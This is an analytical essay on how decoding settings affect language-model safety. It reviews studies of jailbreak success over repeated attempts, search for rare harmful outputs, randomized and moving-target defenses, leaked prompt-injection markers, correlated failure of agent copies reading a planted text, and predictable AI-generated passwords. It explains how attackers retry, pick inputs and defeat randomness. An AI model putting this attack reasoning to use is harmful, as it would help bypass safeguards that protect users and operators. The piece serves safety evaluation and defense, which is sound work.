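The models' decisions became less consistent as temperature rose, although Qwen 3's consistency barely changed above 0.3. But the models didn't comply more often at higher temperatures. Across all four models, full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen's other counts imply an average of about 6% over the four temperatures.

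This is possible because the stability measure counts changes in both directions. Suppose that with greedy decoding a model always complies with 8 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 92. At a higher temperature, it complies with those 8 half the time and with 10 of the others 10% of the time. The average risk falls from 8% to 5%, while the number of requests with an inconsistent decision rises from 0 to 18. The number of requests that can produce a harmful answer also rises, from 8 to 18.

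Larsen's less reassuring explanation is that responses at a temperature of 1 may be too incoherent to help with the request. This is plausible, since the small Llama model in Yang and colleagues' tests also lost accuracy at this temperature without truncation. Larsen did not measure coherence, so his data can't distinguish better refusals from worse answers.

Larsen's lowest and highest temperatures are equivalent to the lowest and highest values of p at T = 1, which give greedy decoding and unrestricted sampling. Switching from unrestricted sampling to greedy decoding made Llama's decisions much more consistent. It also raised the overall rate of compliance, so greedy decoding was less safe than unrestricted sampling by that measure. These results don't show what happens at p = 0.9 or p = 0.5, because the risk can rise and fall several times between the extremes.

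The inconsistent decisions were concentrated in requests where it isn't obvious what the model should do. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% had a Safety Stability Index below 0.8, and the model complied with such requests 45.9% of the time. None of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below 0.8. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so these categories are approximate. Many changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Over all 20 responses, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when partial answers counted as refusals.

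### What the judge adds

Greedy decoding often gave different texts for different seeds, though it should give the same one, probably because of small rounding differences in the graphics processors. Llama gave five identical texts for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also inconsistent, giving different labels to 3.61% of identical response pairs from Qwen 2.5 and 0.44% of those from Llama.

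The choice of judge affects the compliance rate even more. On the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, Haiku labeled 8.3% as full compliance, and Llama 3.1 70B labeled 5.6%. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with a changed decision fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against attributing the whole drop to judge error, because judges disagree on borderline responses, which are also where a model's real decisions vary most.

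A judge's errors can create a difference between two decoding settings that have the same risk. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate a test should report on average:

Measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate of harmful responses, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose α is 3% at both settings and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at a low temperature and 4% at a high one, where the text is stranger, the measured rates are 3.7% and 6.6%. The higher temperature would look almost twice as dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to compare models and attacks, but it works the same way for decoding settings.

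### How many responses to test

Larsen recommends sampling one response per request with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten when a test mixes temperatures. He treated the majority label from all five seeds as correct and calculated how often a smaller sample from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with it. With greedy decoding, one response was nearly always enough. Three responses gave 97.4% agreement at a temperature of 0.3, 96.0% at 0.7 and 94.8% at 1.

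These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the smaller samples come from the same five responses that determine the correct label. A sample of all five necessarily agrees with the label 100% of the time.

They also describe the model's usual decision, which may not be what a safety tester needs to know. If a model complies once in fifty attempts, a tester who sees three refusals will agree with the majority label but miss the risk. Larsen's advice suits a benchmark that ranks models by what they normally do, but not a search for rare failures.

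### Retrying at higher temperatures

Rare failures matter most when someone can repeat a request. Raising the temperature may make a model more likely to refuse on a single attempt, but also more likely to give a harmful answer at least once over many attempts. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 16% of plainly worded requests with greedy decoding and to 12% at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. After 1,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 61% of requests at 0.7 and 71% at 1.

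Larsen estimated how soon a retry would succeed. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 responses complied. For half of these, the expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two or fewer. The estimate excludes requests where the model complies too rarely to have done so in 20 responses, so it describes the cases where compliance is easy to get.

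*Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters at much higher temperatures, using a fixed truncation rule for each model. The researchers checked whether each model still refused, when sampled, the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of responses were still refusals, and the lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts. With ten samples per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal.

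Those percentages don't measure harm, because about half of the 2,650 test prompts were ones a model should answer, and answering a harmless prompt after wrongly refusing it is an improvement. The test also starts from greedy refusals, so it misses harmful greedy answers that become refusals when the model samples. Larsen's compliance rate captures changes in both directions. For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, between 0.7% and 1.4% of responses at a temperature of 2 were harmful.

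### Harmful responses that are possible but rare

Sampling is an inefficient way to find very rare responses. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) instead searched for any harmful response above a minimum probability under given decoding settings. They tested eight models on 128 harmful prompts, searching for up to ten minutes per prompt. For comparison, they also sampled responses in the ordinary way until they had generated as much text as the search had.

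| Model, at its default settings | Found by ordinary sampling | Found by search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

Vicuna had the lowest default threshold of the eight models (p = 0.6) and by far the worst result. A low p may help, but it can't make up for weak safety training.

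Lin and colleagues also changed the decoding rule on Llama 3.1 8B. With the default top-p sampling (p = 0.9, temperature 0.6), the search found a harmful response for 31 of the 128 prompts (24.22%). With top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90% of prompts, whether k was 5, 10 or 20.

Top-p and top-k sampling differ most where the model is nearly certain. Suppose one token that begins a refusal has a probability of 99%, three others that begin refusals share 0.96%, and one that begins a compliant answer has 0.02%. Top-p at p = 0.9 keeps only the first token, whereas top-k at k = 5 also keeps the compliant one, because it keeps the five highest-ranked tokens, however improbable. Lin and colleagues found an average of 2.33 candidate tokens per step for Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings and 1.77 for the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with five at every step for top-k at k = 5.

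They conclude that top-p tests measure how strongly a model concentrates its probability on refusing, and that top-k tests show what else it could write. That is fair, but the complying opening in the example has a probability of only 0.02% under top-k, so someone would have to send the prompt about 5,000 times to see it once. The share of prompts with a possible harmful response rose from 24% to over 90%, but this indicates little about how often users would get one.

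The study's limit on improbability doesn't supply that frequency either, because it is relative. A response of n tokens counts only if its probability is at least

τ(n) = ε × Lₙ

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled response, and ε, the likelihood budget, is normally 10⁻⁴. Lₙ works like the match probability defined earlier, applied to openings of n tokens, and the researchers estimated it from harmless prompts. They liken a budget of 10⁻⁴ to a jailbreak that appears once in 10,000 responses. For a text of any length, though, the real figure can be far lower. If a model has two equally likely options at every step, Lₙ for 20 tokens is about one in a million, so a particular harmful response could qualify with a probability of one in 10 billion.

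The budget doesn't cap the total risk, because many harmful responses that each fall below it could together be common. On Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings, changing the budget from 1 to 10⁻⁸ raised the share of prompts for which the search found harmful responses from 12.5% to 31.25%.

A failed search is weak evidence of safety, because the search may only have run out of time. For Llama 3.1 8B, it timed out on 89 prompts (69.53%) and succeeded on 31. It ruled out every response within the budget for only the remaining 8.

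The choice of judge is another weak point, because a judge that is too lenient can inflate the count of jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues compared five judges on Llama 2 and chose the one with which the search found the most jailbreaks. The rate was 70% with that judge and 52.6% with a larger judge from the same family.

Their comparison with greedy testing has the same limits. Researchers usually test jailbreaks on a single greedy response. On Llama 3.1, greedy testing found harmful responses to 25.0% of one set of attack prompts, while the search found them for 39.1%. For another set on Qwen 3, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%. A greedy test therefore misses many prompts that could produce a harmful answer in deployment, where models usually sample. These results don't show that a sampled response is more likely to be harmful than the greedy one.

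### Does safety training fit the default settings?

Lin and colleagues found that 30 of the 128 prompts seemed safe on Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings but yielded a harmful response under every alternative they tried. In an earlier study of decoding attacks, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had proposed that safety training overfits to a model's default settings, and Lin and colleagues take their result as support for this. Developers probably generate training responses and test the model at the same default settings, so they would see that training had worked there but not how the model behaves at other settings.

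Some safety evaluations don't vary decoding settings. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), for example, ran every open model at its suggested temperature, top-k and top-p and kept those settings the same for all its datasets.

But the narrow default setting, p = 0.9 with a temperature of 0.6, is a simpler explanation for the 30 prompts. It excludes most alternative tokens when one token has nearly all the probability. A wider setting would expose more harmful responses even if the developers had never considered decoding. A model that became less safe at settings both narrower and wider than its default would be better evidence of overfitting.

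Lin and colleagues tested p = 0.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. They plot the result but discuss only the gap between top-p and top-k, and they give no number for the difference between p = 0.8 and p = 0.9. Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation. At the same temperature, every token in the nucleus at p = 0.8 is also in the nucleus at p = 0.9, so any response possible at the lower threshold is also possible at the higher one. If a search succeeds only at p = 0.8, the cause must be the time limit or the likelihood budget. Counting possible responses is therefore almost bound to make a lower p look safer, and it misses cases in which a lower p makes an already possible harmful response more frequent.

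The measured rates of harmful responses give the hypothesis little support. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks*, Llama 3.1 8B was no safer on a single attempt at a temperature of 0.7, which is close to its default, than at 1. It gave harmful responses slightly more often under greedy decoding, at 16% against 12%. Overfitting could explain this difference, but so could greedy decoding removing refusals that ranked second in probability.

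Further training can shrink the gap. Lin and colleagues repeated their search on a model that had gone through latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations while training it to behave safely. They found no harmful responses at the model's default settings, and with top-k at k = 5 they found them for only three of the 128 prompts (2.34%). Failing to find a harmful response to a prompt doesn't prove that the model can't produce one.

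### Tests that vary p

The most informative test of p so far is an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues on Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They reran 49 decoding settings, which vary temperature, k and p, from a study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues on 100 malicious prompts. They drew 49 responses for each prompt and setting, so they could calculate the risk from a single attempt and from 49 attempts.

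The single-attempt risk stayed near 20% at every setting except the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, k and p. Chouldechova and colleagues say their results partly contradict Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' conclusion that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova's group attributes the high success rates to combining a wide choice of tokens with many attempts.

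Lowering p therefore made little difference to the average risk of a harmful answer when a prompt was asked once, but it reduced the risk over 49 attempts because fewer prompts had any chance of producing one. The models date from 2023, and the flat average may hide some prompts that became riskier as p fell and others that became safer.

A test on newer reasoning models gave a similar result but is harder to interpret. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce PreSafe, which trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it reasons. They applied it to two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, then varied temperature, p and k. Their normal evaluation settings were a temperature of 0.6 and p = 0.95, with no limit on k.

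Attack success generally rose with temperature, p and k. Temperature had the largest effect, with a steep rise at temperatures above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past safety training. The effects of p and k were milder, though safety still got worse at very high values. Chen and colleagues plot these results without listing the rates, and a mild slope could easily be noise. Their WildJailbreak test has 250 prompts, so a success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points from the choice of prompts alone.

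They also used a less accurate judge to decide whether attacks had succeeded in the decoding tests, GPT-4o-mini instead of the DeepSeek-V3.2 used in the main experiments. In their own comparison, a vote among four judges rejected nearly a quarter of the responses that GPT-4o-mini counted as successful attacks. If GPT-4o-mini makes that mistake more often when the text is more random, part of the upward trend comes from the judge's errors.

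The training itself had a much clearer effect. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PreSafe reduced the success rate from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak and from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongReject, a set of 313 plainer harmful requests. The mild effect of p is compatible with *SafeChain*, which found no significant effect in reasoning models, because a small true effect could produce either result.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures how many bits of information each response gives an attacker and how many queries a successful attack needs. The two were inversely proportional, so an attacker who learns half as much per query needs about twice as many queries. Lowering either temperature or p reduced the information per response and raised the number of queries needed. This supports using a lower p against attackers who learn from a series of responses, but the risk to someone who asks once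 is a separate question.

Of the three studies that bear most directly on refusals under changed settings, only Chen and colleagues' shows a trend that favors a lower p, and the trend is weak. Larsen's results favor narrow settings for consistency but not for average compliance. Lin and colleagues show that p = 0.9 excludes many harmful responses that top-k admits, which supports having a threshold but not lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5. Chouldechova and colleagues' repeated-attempt results support a lower p more strongly than any of these, specifically when an attacker retries.

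### Keeping refusals without lowering p

A developer who wants varied text can still use greedy decoding for refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* proposes a method that first generates the start of a response greedily. If it matches an entry on a list of known refusal openings, the system continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, the system discards that text and samples from the original prompt as usual.

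At a temperature of 2, this raised the average share of greedy refusals that held from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. Sampling stayed normal for at least 98.1% of the prompts that a model would have answered anyway, and the typical delay was 2% to 4%.

The method keeps a model's greedy refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If the model complies with a harmful prompt under greedy decoding, the check finds no refusal and the system samples an answer with the same risk as before.

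## The argument that fixed responses help targeted attacks

The case against a low p comes from computer security, where attackers exploit systems that always behave the same way. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) describes a spammer who guesses which features of an email a filter checks, then changes or removes them. Yang proposes adding randomness to the filter, both in training and in use. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) apply similar reasoning to chatbots in *FlexLLM*, arguing that once someone finds a jailbreak, it keeps working because the model stays the same.

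According to this argument, an attacker can learn how a system usually responds, and a low top-p value makes that response recur by limiting sampling to fewer tokens. An input that works once will then keep working, whereas more random sampling would make it unreliable.

This argument applies to systems run by someone other than the attacker. A person who has downloaded an open model can choose any decoding settings, so the developer's choice of p doesn't restrict them.

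### What each response gives away

Fixed responses make an attack quick to test, because one response shows what the model will do next time. Suppose an attacker has two inputs, one that works 45% of the time and one that works 55% of the time. With sampling, the attacker would have to test each input about 134 times to have a 95% chance of picking the better one. If the model always uses its most likely opening, and that opening is a refusal for the first input and compliance for the second, one test of each is enough.

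However, an attacker who sends the same input to a fixed system again learns nothing new. *Bits Leaked per Query* measures what attackers learn as mutual information, written I(Z;T). Here T is something the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack will succeed, and Z is what they see in one response. I(Z;T) is the number of bits by which seeing Z reduces their uncertainty about T. To bring the chance of error down to ε, the attacker needs about this many queries:

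N = log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

For a 1% chance of error, an attacker who learns 0.1 bits per response needs about 66 queries, and one who learns 0.05 bits needs about 133. The paper presents these figures as strict minimums, but that can't be right in general. If a response settled a yes-or-no question with certainty, it would carry at most one bit, and the formula would give a minimum of nearly seven queries when one is enough. The formula works better as an approximation when each response reveals little.

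The paper reports that attackers need more queries at a lower p or temperature, based on tests with p between 0.95 and 0.5 and temperature between 1 and 0.3. The attackers tried to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers and recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. The paper plots averages over seven models and gives no figure for the effect of p alone.

Attackers needed far fewer queries when the provider displayed more information. Those who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. This pattern held only for attackers who adjusted each query to the previous responses. Those who only rephrased their request made little use of the extra information and needed far more queries.

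A low p therefore makes it easier to test whether a particular input works, but it seems to provide less information to an attacker who is still searching for a working input.

### When a working input keeps working

With sampling, an input that works once may rarely work again. Suppose an attacker tries 100 inputs once each, and each has a 2% chance of working. About two will succeed, but each of those still has only a 2% chance of working the next time. If the system instead always gives the same response to the same input, and two of the 100 inputs work, those two will work every time. The attacker sees about two successes in either case, but can rely on them only if the responses are fixed.

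This reliability requires the whole input to stay the same, but in practice much of it changes. An assistant reads a planted text together with the user's request, the earlier conversation and the developer's instructions, so a text that succeeds in one conversation may fail in another even with greedy decoding. The provider may also update the model. Atil and colleagues found that even settings that should remove all randomness don't always give repeatable output.

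The reliability gained by lowering p depends on the single-attempt risk q. Two responses to the same prompt lead to the same decision with probability q² + (1 − q)². Two of the invented prompts used to illustrate cutting the tail had risks of 2% and 55%. For the first, two decisions already match 96.1% of the time, so lowering p can add only about four percentage points. For the second, they match 50.5% of the time, and lowering p to 0.5 raises this to 100% because the model then always complies.

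### Retrying

Randomness makes any one attempt unreliable, but many attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, the repeated-attempt risk is

R(N) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

where N is the number of attempts. The term (1 − q)ᴺ is the probability that every attempt fails.

At q = 2%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 86.7% chance of succeeding at least once. Any threshold that excludes the complying opening reduces the risk at that step to zero, however many times the attacker tries, because this prompt worked only when random sampling selected that opening.

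At q = 55%, an attacker who tries five times has a 98.2% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering p to 0.5 is worse because the first attempt is then certain to succeed, but sampling delays the attacker only slightly, raising the average number of attempts needed from 1 to 1.8.

Randomness is a more useful defense when attempts are limited. If a provider suspends an account after three failed attempts, sampling gives the attacker a 5.9% chance of success at q = 2% and a 90.9% chance at q = 55%. A limit therefore protects well only when failures are rare and the attacker can't open another account.

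The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using an average risk across prompts can exaggerate the danger. If half the prompts in a set have a 4% risk per attempt and the other half have none, the average is 2%, for which the formula gives an 86.7% chance of success after 100 attempts. But an attacker who tried each prompt 100 times would succeed with only about 49% of them.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) make the same objection to randomized image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They call the problem the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomized classifier is right with probability a on each attempt, it is right N times in a row with probability aᴺ, which falls as N grows. A classifier that draws its random numbers once and reuses them gives the same answer to the same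 input every time, so retrying achieves nothing.

To test this, they used a defense that adds random noise to several copies of an image and takes a majority vote on what the image shows. Against repeated attempts, the defense was less robust with fresh noise than with reused noise in every comparison, including with 100 copies per vote, the number its inventors used.

A chatbot provider could reuse one set of random numbers whenever it receives the same prompt. That prompt would then always get the same response, but the average risk of a single attempt across many prompts wouldn't change, whereas lowering p also changes which responses are possible. The table shows how many of 100 prompts would produce at least one harmful answer, on average, if all 100 had the same risk and behaved like one of the two invented prompts.

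| How the model chooses | Each prompt has q = 2% | Each prompt has q = 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New draw each time, 1 attempt | 2 | 55 |
| New draw each time, 5 attempts | 10 | 98 |
| New draw each time, 100 attempts | 87 | 100 |
| Same draw reused, any number of attempts | 2 | 55 |
| p = 0.5, any number of attempts | 0 | 100 |

Against a persistent attacker, reusing the draw is never worse than drawing again, while lowering p gives the best result in one column and the worst in the other. The row for reused draws overstates their benefit, though, because an attacker can get a new draw by rewording the prompt.

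Most of the evidence suggests that attacks succeed more often at higher temperatures, the opposite of what we would expect if randomness made them unreliable enough to matter. In *SafeChain*, a safety score for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 30% to below 20% as temperature rose to 1.2. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four undefended models with 100 attempts per request. At temperature 1, 95–98 out of 100 requests succeeded at least once, compared with 74–86 at temperature 0. Both results concern temperature, not p.

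### One planted text and a thousand readers

The argument against fixed responses is strongest when the attacker gets only one attempt at each target. Suppose a scammer hides instructions in a web page that 1,000 copies of an assistant will each read once. If each copy samples independently and has a 55% chance of being misled, the instructions will mislead about 550 copies, and between 519 and 581 about 95% of the time. If all the copies make the same fixed choice, the instructions will mislead either all of them or none. This is an example of correlated failure, in which one cause makes many systems fail together.

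Correlation makes losing nearly all the copies more likely, but it doesn't by itself raise the average damage. If all 1,000 copies reuse one random draw and the attacker can't test it beforehand, there is a 55% chance of losing all of them and a 45% chance of losing none, so the average loss is 550, the same as with independent draws. But the probability that more than 900 copies fail is 55%, compared with practically zero for independent draws. This matters if losing all the copies at once is much worse than losing half of them, for example because no working copy is left to take over.

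At a threshold as low as p = 0.5, the model always follows the text in this example, so all 1,000 copies fail. An attacker who can test inputs on a private copy of the model can search for a text whose harmful continuation ranks just above the safe one. Such a text succeeds a little more than half the time under full sampling and every time when only the top token remains. Attackers who choose their inputs will favor those that a low threshold makes more dangerous, so averages over a standard set of harmful prompts can understate this risk.

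For a text with a risk of 2%, however, sampling is the less safe option. It misleads about 20 of the 1,000 copies, while a threshold that excludes the harmful continuation protects all of them. Even this small failure rate could be enough for an attacker who needs only one copy to fail, for instance to get into a company's network. Randomness helps such an attacker because each copy is another attempt, and the chance that all 1,000 resist is about one in 600 million.

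Correlated failure also weakens systems in which several copies check one another. Suppose three copies vote on whether to follow an instruction, and each is wrong 2% of the time. If they sample independently, the majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time. If they share one random draw, they all make the same mistake, so the majority is still wrong 2% of the time. But if each copy is wrong 55% of the time, independent voting raises the error rate to 57.5%. Voting therefore helps only when each copy is right more often than not, and in those cases a low p may remove the error without a vote.

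Real copies are less alike than in these calculations because they process the planted text alongside different users' requests. The risk therefore varies between copies, and even under greedy decoding some may follow the text while others do not.

### Who gains when a failure repeats

Fixed responses help defenders too. A developer who receives a report of a harmful response can send the same input, see the same failure and check whether a repair works. With sampling, a report of a response that appears once in fifty attempts may look mistaken. To be 95% confident that a repair has reduced one prompt's failure rate to below 1%, a tester would need 299 responses in a row without a failure. With a fixed response, one test is enough, but it only shows that the repair works for that exact input.

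Lucas and colleagues also object to randomness in defenses because it makes testing harder. When a classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, a tester can systematically try small changes to the image and record which ones cause a mistake. If the answer varies, an apparent success may be luck. They argue that randomness has made several published defenses look stronger than they were.

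Whether the attacker or the defender gains more from repetition depends on how fast each can act. If 1,000 copies read a planted text one after another and the operator blocks it after the first failure, the text misleads only one copy whether or not the response is fixed. If all the copies read it within a minute, the operator has no time to react, and a fixed harmful response means that all 1,000 are misled.

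A provider can also get much of the defender's advantage without a low p by recording the random seed, the decoding settings and the full input for each response. Its engineers can then usually replay a failure that happened under sampling, although rounding differences between computers may sometimes prevent an exact replay. Users would still receive varied responses, and outsiders without the seed couldn't replay them.

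### Defenses that vary on purpose

Some defenses change a system's settings or inputs between requests, an approach security researchers call moving target defense. Its usefulness depends on whether different attacks work at different settings.

Suppose one attack always works at setting A and never at setting B, while another always works at B and never at A. If the provider always uses the same setting, an attacker who discovers it will succeed every time. If the provider picks a setting at random for each request, either attack works half the time. This helps against a single attempt, but an attacker who tries five times still has a 96.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

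If one attack works best at every setting, randomizing is no better than using the safest setting all the time. The single-attempt risk becomes an average of the risks at the different settings, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the invented example, choosing at random between p = 1 and p = 0.5 gives the usually refused prompt a risk of 1% and the usually answered one a risk of 77.5%. An attacker would pick the usually answered prompt at either threshold, so the provider would do better to keep p at 1, where that prompt's risk is 55%.

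*FlexLLM* tests such a defense for developers who can't change a model's weights. For each request, the defense picks a temperature between 0.1 and 1, a p between 0.7 and 1, a k between 10 and 500, and one of several system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Chen, Guo and Yan first tried the settings and system prompts on harmful requests to decide which to favor. They then tested the defense against four kinds of jailbreak on five models with about 7 billion parameters each.

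They also compared the full defense with a single fixed decoding strategy and with one picked at random for each request. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and jailbreak, attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time with fixed settings, 14.9% with random ones and 4.0% with the full defense. Random settings did better than fixed ones in six combinations, worse in seven and equally well in seven. Their small average advantage came entirely from one model, Falcon-7B. Varying the settings therefore had almost no effect on its own, and most of the full defense's benefit must have come from choosing good settings, good system prompts or both.

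Even the result for the full defense is uncertain. The procedure, as published, gives less weight to settings that produce refusals, although the defense is meant to make models refuse jailbreaks. For one model, two of the paper's tables list the same four success rates but match them to different attacks. Most of the test requests came from the same collection as the requests used to choose the settings, which may make the defense look better than it would on new requests. The researchers used jailbreak prompts from an earlier study and didn't measure how quickly an attacker who retried or adapted would succeed.

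In their preliminary tests on two of the models, low values of p and k did not necessarily lead to more jailbreaks, and the safest combination of settings differed between the models. These tests covered p only from 0.7 to 1, so they don't show what happens when p is low enough that most steps have only one token to sample from.

Other randomized defenses change the model's input instead of its decoding. They aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat only as data. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes putting such text between two markers, chosen at random for each request, and telling the model that everything between them is user input. An attacker who can't predict the markers will find it harder to imitate the end of the input and add instructions after it.

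That system draws its markers from a fixed list of 84 pairs. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, point out that if a response reveals one pair, an attacker can use it against any later request for which the system picks that pair again. They call the extent of this damage the "blast radius", and it resembles correlated failure because one discovery affects many requests. Their version creates a new pair for every request, so a leaked pair is useless afterwards. The software generates these markers outside the model, so p has no influence on them. (A low p can matter when a model itself writes something whose value lies in secrecy.)

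On Llama-3.3-70B, one type of injection succeeded in 88 of 100 tests with the fixed list and in 38 of 100 with new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the numbers were 45 and 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that the method helps most on models that are easier to attack in the first place.

Unpredictability may not have caused the improvement on Llama. No markers leaked in these tests, and the attack text was the same each time, so the attacker could not have used a marker learned earlier. The new markers also looked different from those on the list, and their format may have made the boundary clearer to the model. A comparison with one fixed marker in the new format would separate the two explanations.

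The tests do support the narrower claim about leaks. One attack made the model reveal its markers in 46.7% of tests with the fixed list and in none with new markers. But when another attack directly told the model to repeat its markers, the model did so every time with both methods. Making new markers limits how long a leaked one is useful, but it doesn't prevent the leak.

Attackers can also plan for the randomness. Lucas and colleagues recount that attackers defeated random defenses for image classifiers by looking for inputs that worked on average across the random changes. In text, an input that works at eight of ten equally likely settings has an 80% chance of working on a single attempt, even if the attacker doesn't know which setting the system will use next.

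Lucas and colleagues tested whether randomness helped against attackers who knew the whole system by building fixed versions of three random defenses. Two were about as robust as the originals. The third, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, classified 67% of attacked images correctly with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with random noise. Accuracy was 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and three patterns matched the random version, so this defense benefited from a little variety but didn't need unpredictable noise.

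*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) found a similar limit in tests on power grids. The paper's defense varies how a grid operates so that attackers can't use what they have already learned to send it false measurements. Standard checks still detected fewer of the false measurements as the simulated attacker collected more past data. Detection fell fastest under a comparison method that chose its changes by weighing costs against benefits.

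## Outputs that must be hard to guess

A chatbot can create a security problem without a jailbreak when a user asks an innocent question and an attacker can guess the answer. The clearest example is a request for a password. Other risks are coding advice that repeatedly names software that doesn't exist, and a model that reproduces private text from its training data for anyone who supplies the opening words.

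### Passwords

A password drawn evenly from S possibilities has log₂ S bits of entropy, as *Generating 56-bit passwords using Markov Models (and Charles Dickens)* (2015) explains, so one picked from 1,024 has 10 bits. An English keyboard offers 94 printable characters besides the space. If a program draws each of 16 characters evenly from all 94, the password has

16 × log₂ 94 ≈ 105 bits

If only three characters are equally likely at each position, it has

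16 × log₂ 3 ≈ 25 bits

An attacker making a billion guesses a second could try all 43 million of the weaker passwords in less than a tenth of a second, but would need about a million billion years for the stronger ones.

A low p can cause a loss that large only if the model already favors some characters. The table compares two invented models that write 16 characters, one token per character. The first gives all 94 possible characters the same probability. The second gives one character a 60% probability at each position and divides the rest evenly among the other 93.

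| Threshold p | All characters equally likely | One character at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 105 bits | 57 bits |
| 0.9 | 103 bits | 47 bits |
| 0.5 | 89 bits | 0 bits |

For the even model, p = 0.5 halves the number of candidates, which removes one bit of entropy per character and still leaves a strong password. Only a p of about 0.03 would reduce the candidates to three. For the uneven model, p = 0.5 leaves one candidate at each position, so every user gets the same password. Even at p = 1, its 57 bits of entropy overstate the password's strength, because the most likely password has a probability of 0.6¹⁶, or about one in 3,500.

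Real chatbots resemble the uneven model. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular sent three models the request "Please generate a password" 50 times each, at a temperature of 0.7 and in a new conversation every time. GPT-5.2 often gave several passwords per response, so its row covers only the first from each.

| Model | Different passwords in 50 responses | Copies of the most common one | Estimated entropy | Ideal for that length |
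| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 | 27 bits | 98 bits |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 2 | 20 bits | about 120 bits |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 1 | – | – |

The ideal figures assume 70 possible characters. Gemini's 50 passwords all differ, but 41 begin with an upper- or lowercase K.

For Claude, Irregular estimated the entropy by counting how often each character appeared at each position, calculating the entropy of each position and adding up the results. The first character had 2.08 bits instead of the ideal 6.13. This method tends to overstate the total because it ignores dependence between positions. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the probabilities that OpenAI's interface returns for the five most likely tokens at each step. The first character had about 2.19 bits, and the fifteenth had a 99.7% chance of being "2". The total of 20 bits is a rough estimate because these probabilities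 came from a single password.

Someone with a single guess would do far better against Claude than against GPT-5.2, because Claude's most common password made up 36% of the sample, give or take about 13 percentage points. Claude's passwords look stronger by these estimates because they measure entropy, not the probability of the best guess.

Irregular varied Claude's temperature but not p, with ten responses at each setting. At a temperature of 0, all ten contained the password that had been most common at 0.7. A very low p would produce the same result. At 1, the highest temperature Claude allows, two of the ten contained that password, but the sample was too small to tell whether the share had fallen.

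GPT-5.2 assigns "v" a 46.3% probability as the first character of a password, so any p up to 0.463 would make every password start with "v". The five most likely first characters total 81.3%, so p = 0.9 would keep at least six. At the fifteenth character, no ordinary threshold would make any difference. Lowering p can make these passwords even weaker, but raising it to 1 only restores the model's own distribution, which is already far too narrow.

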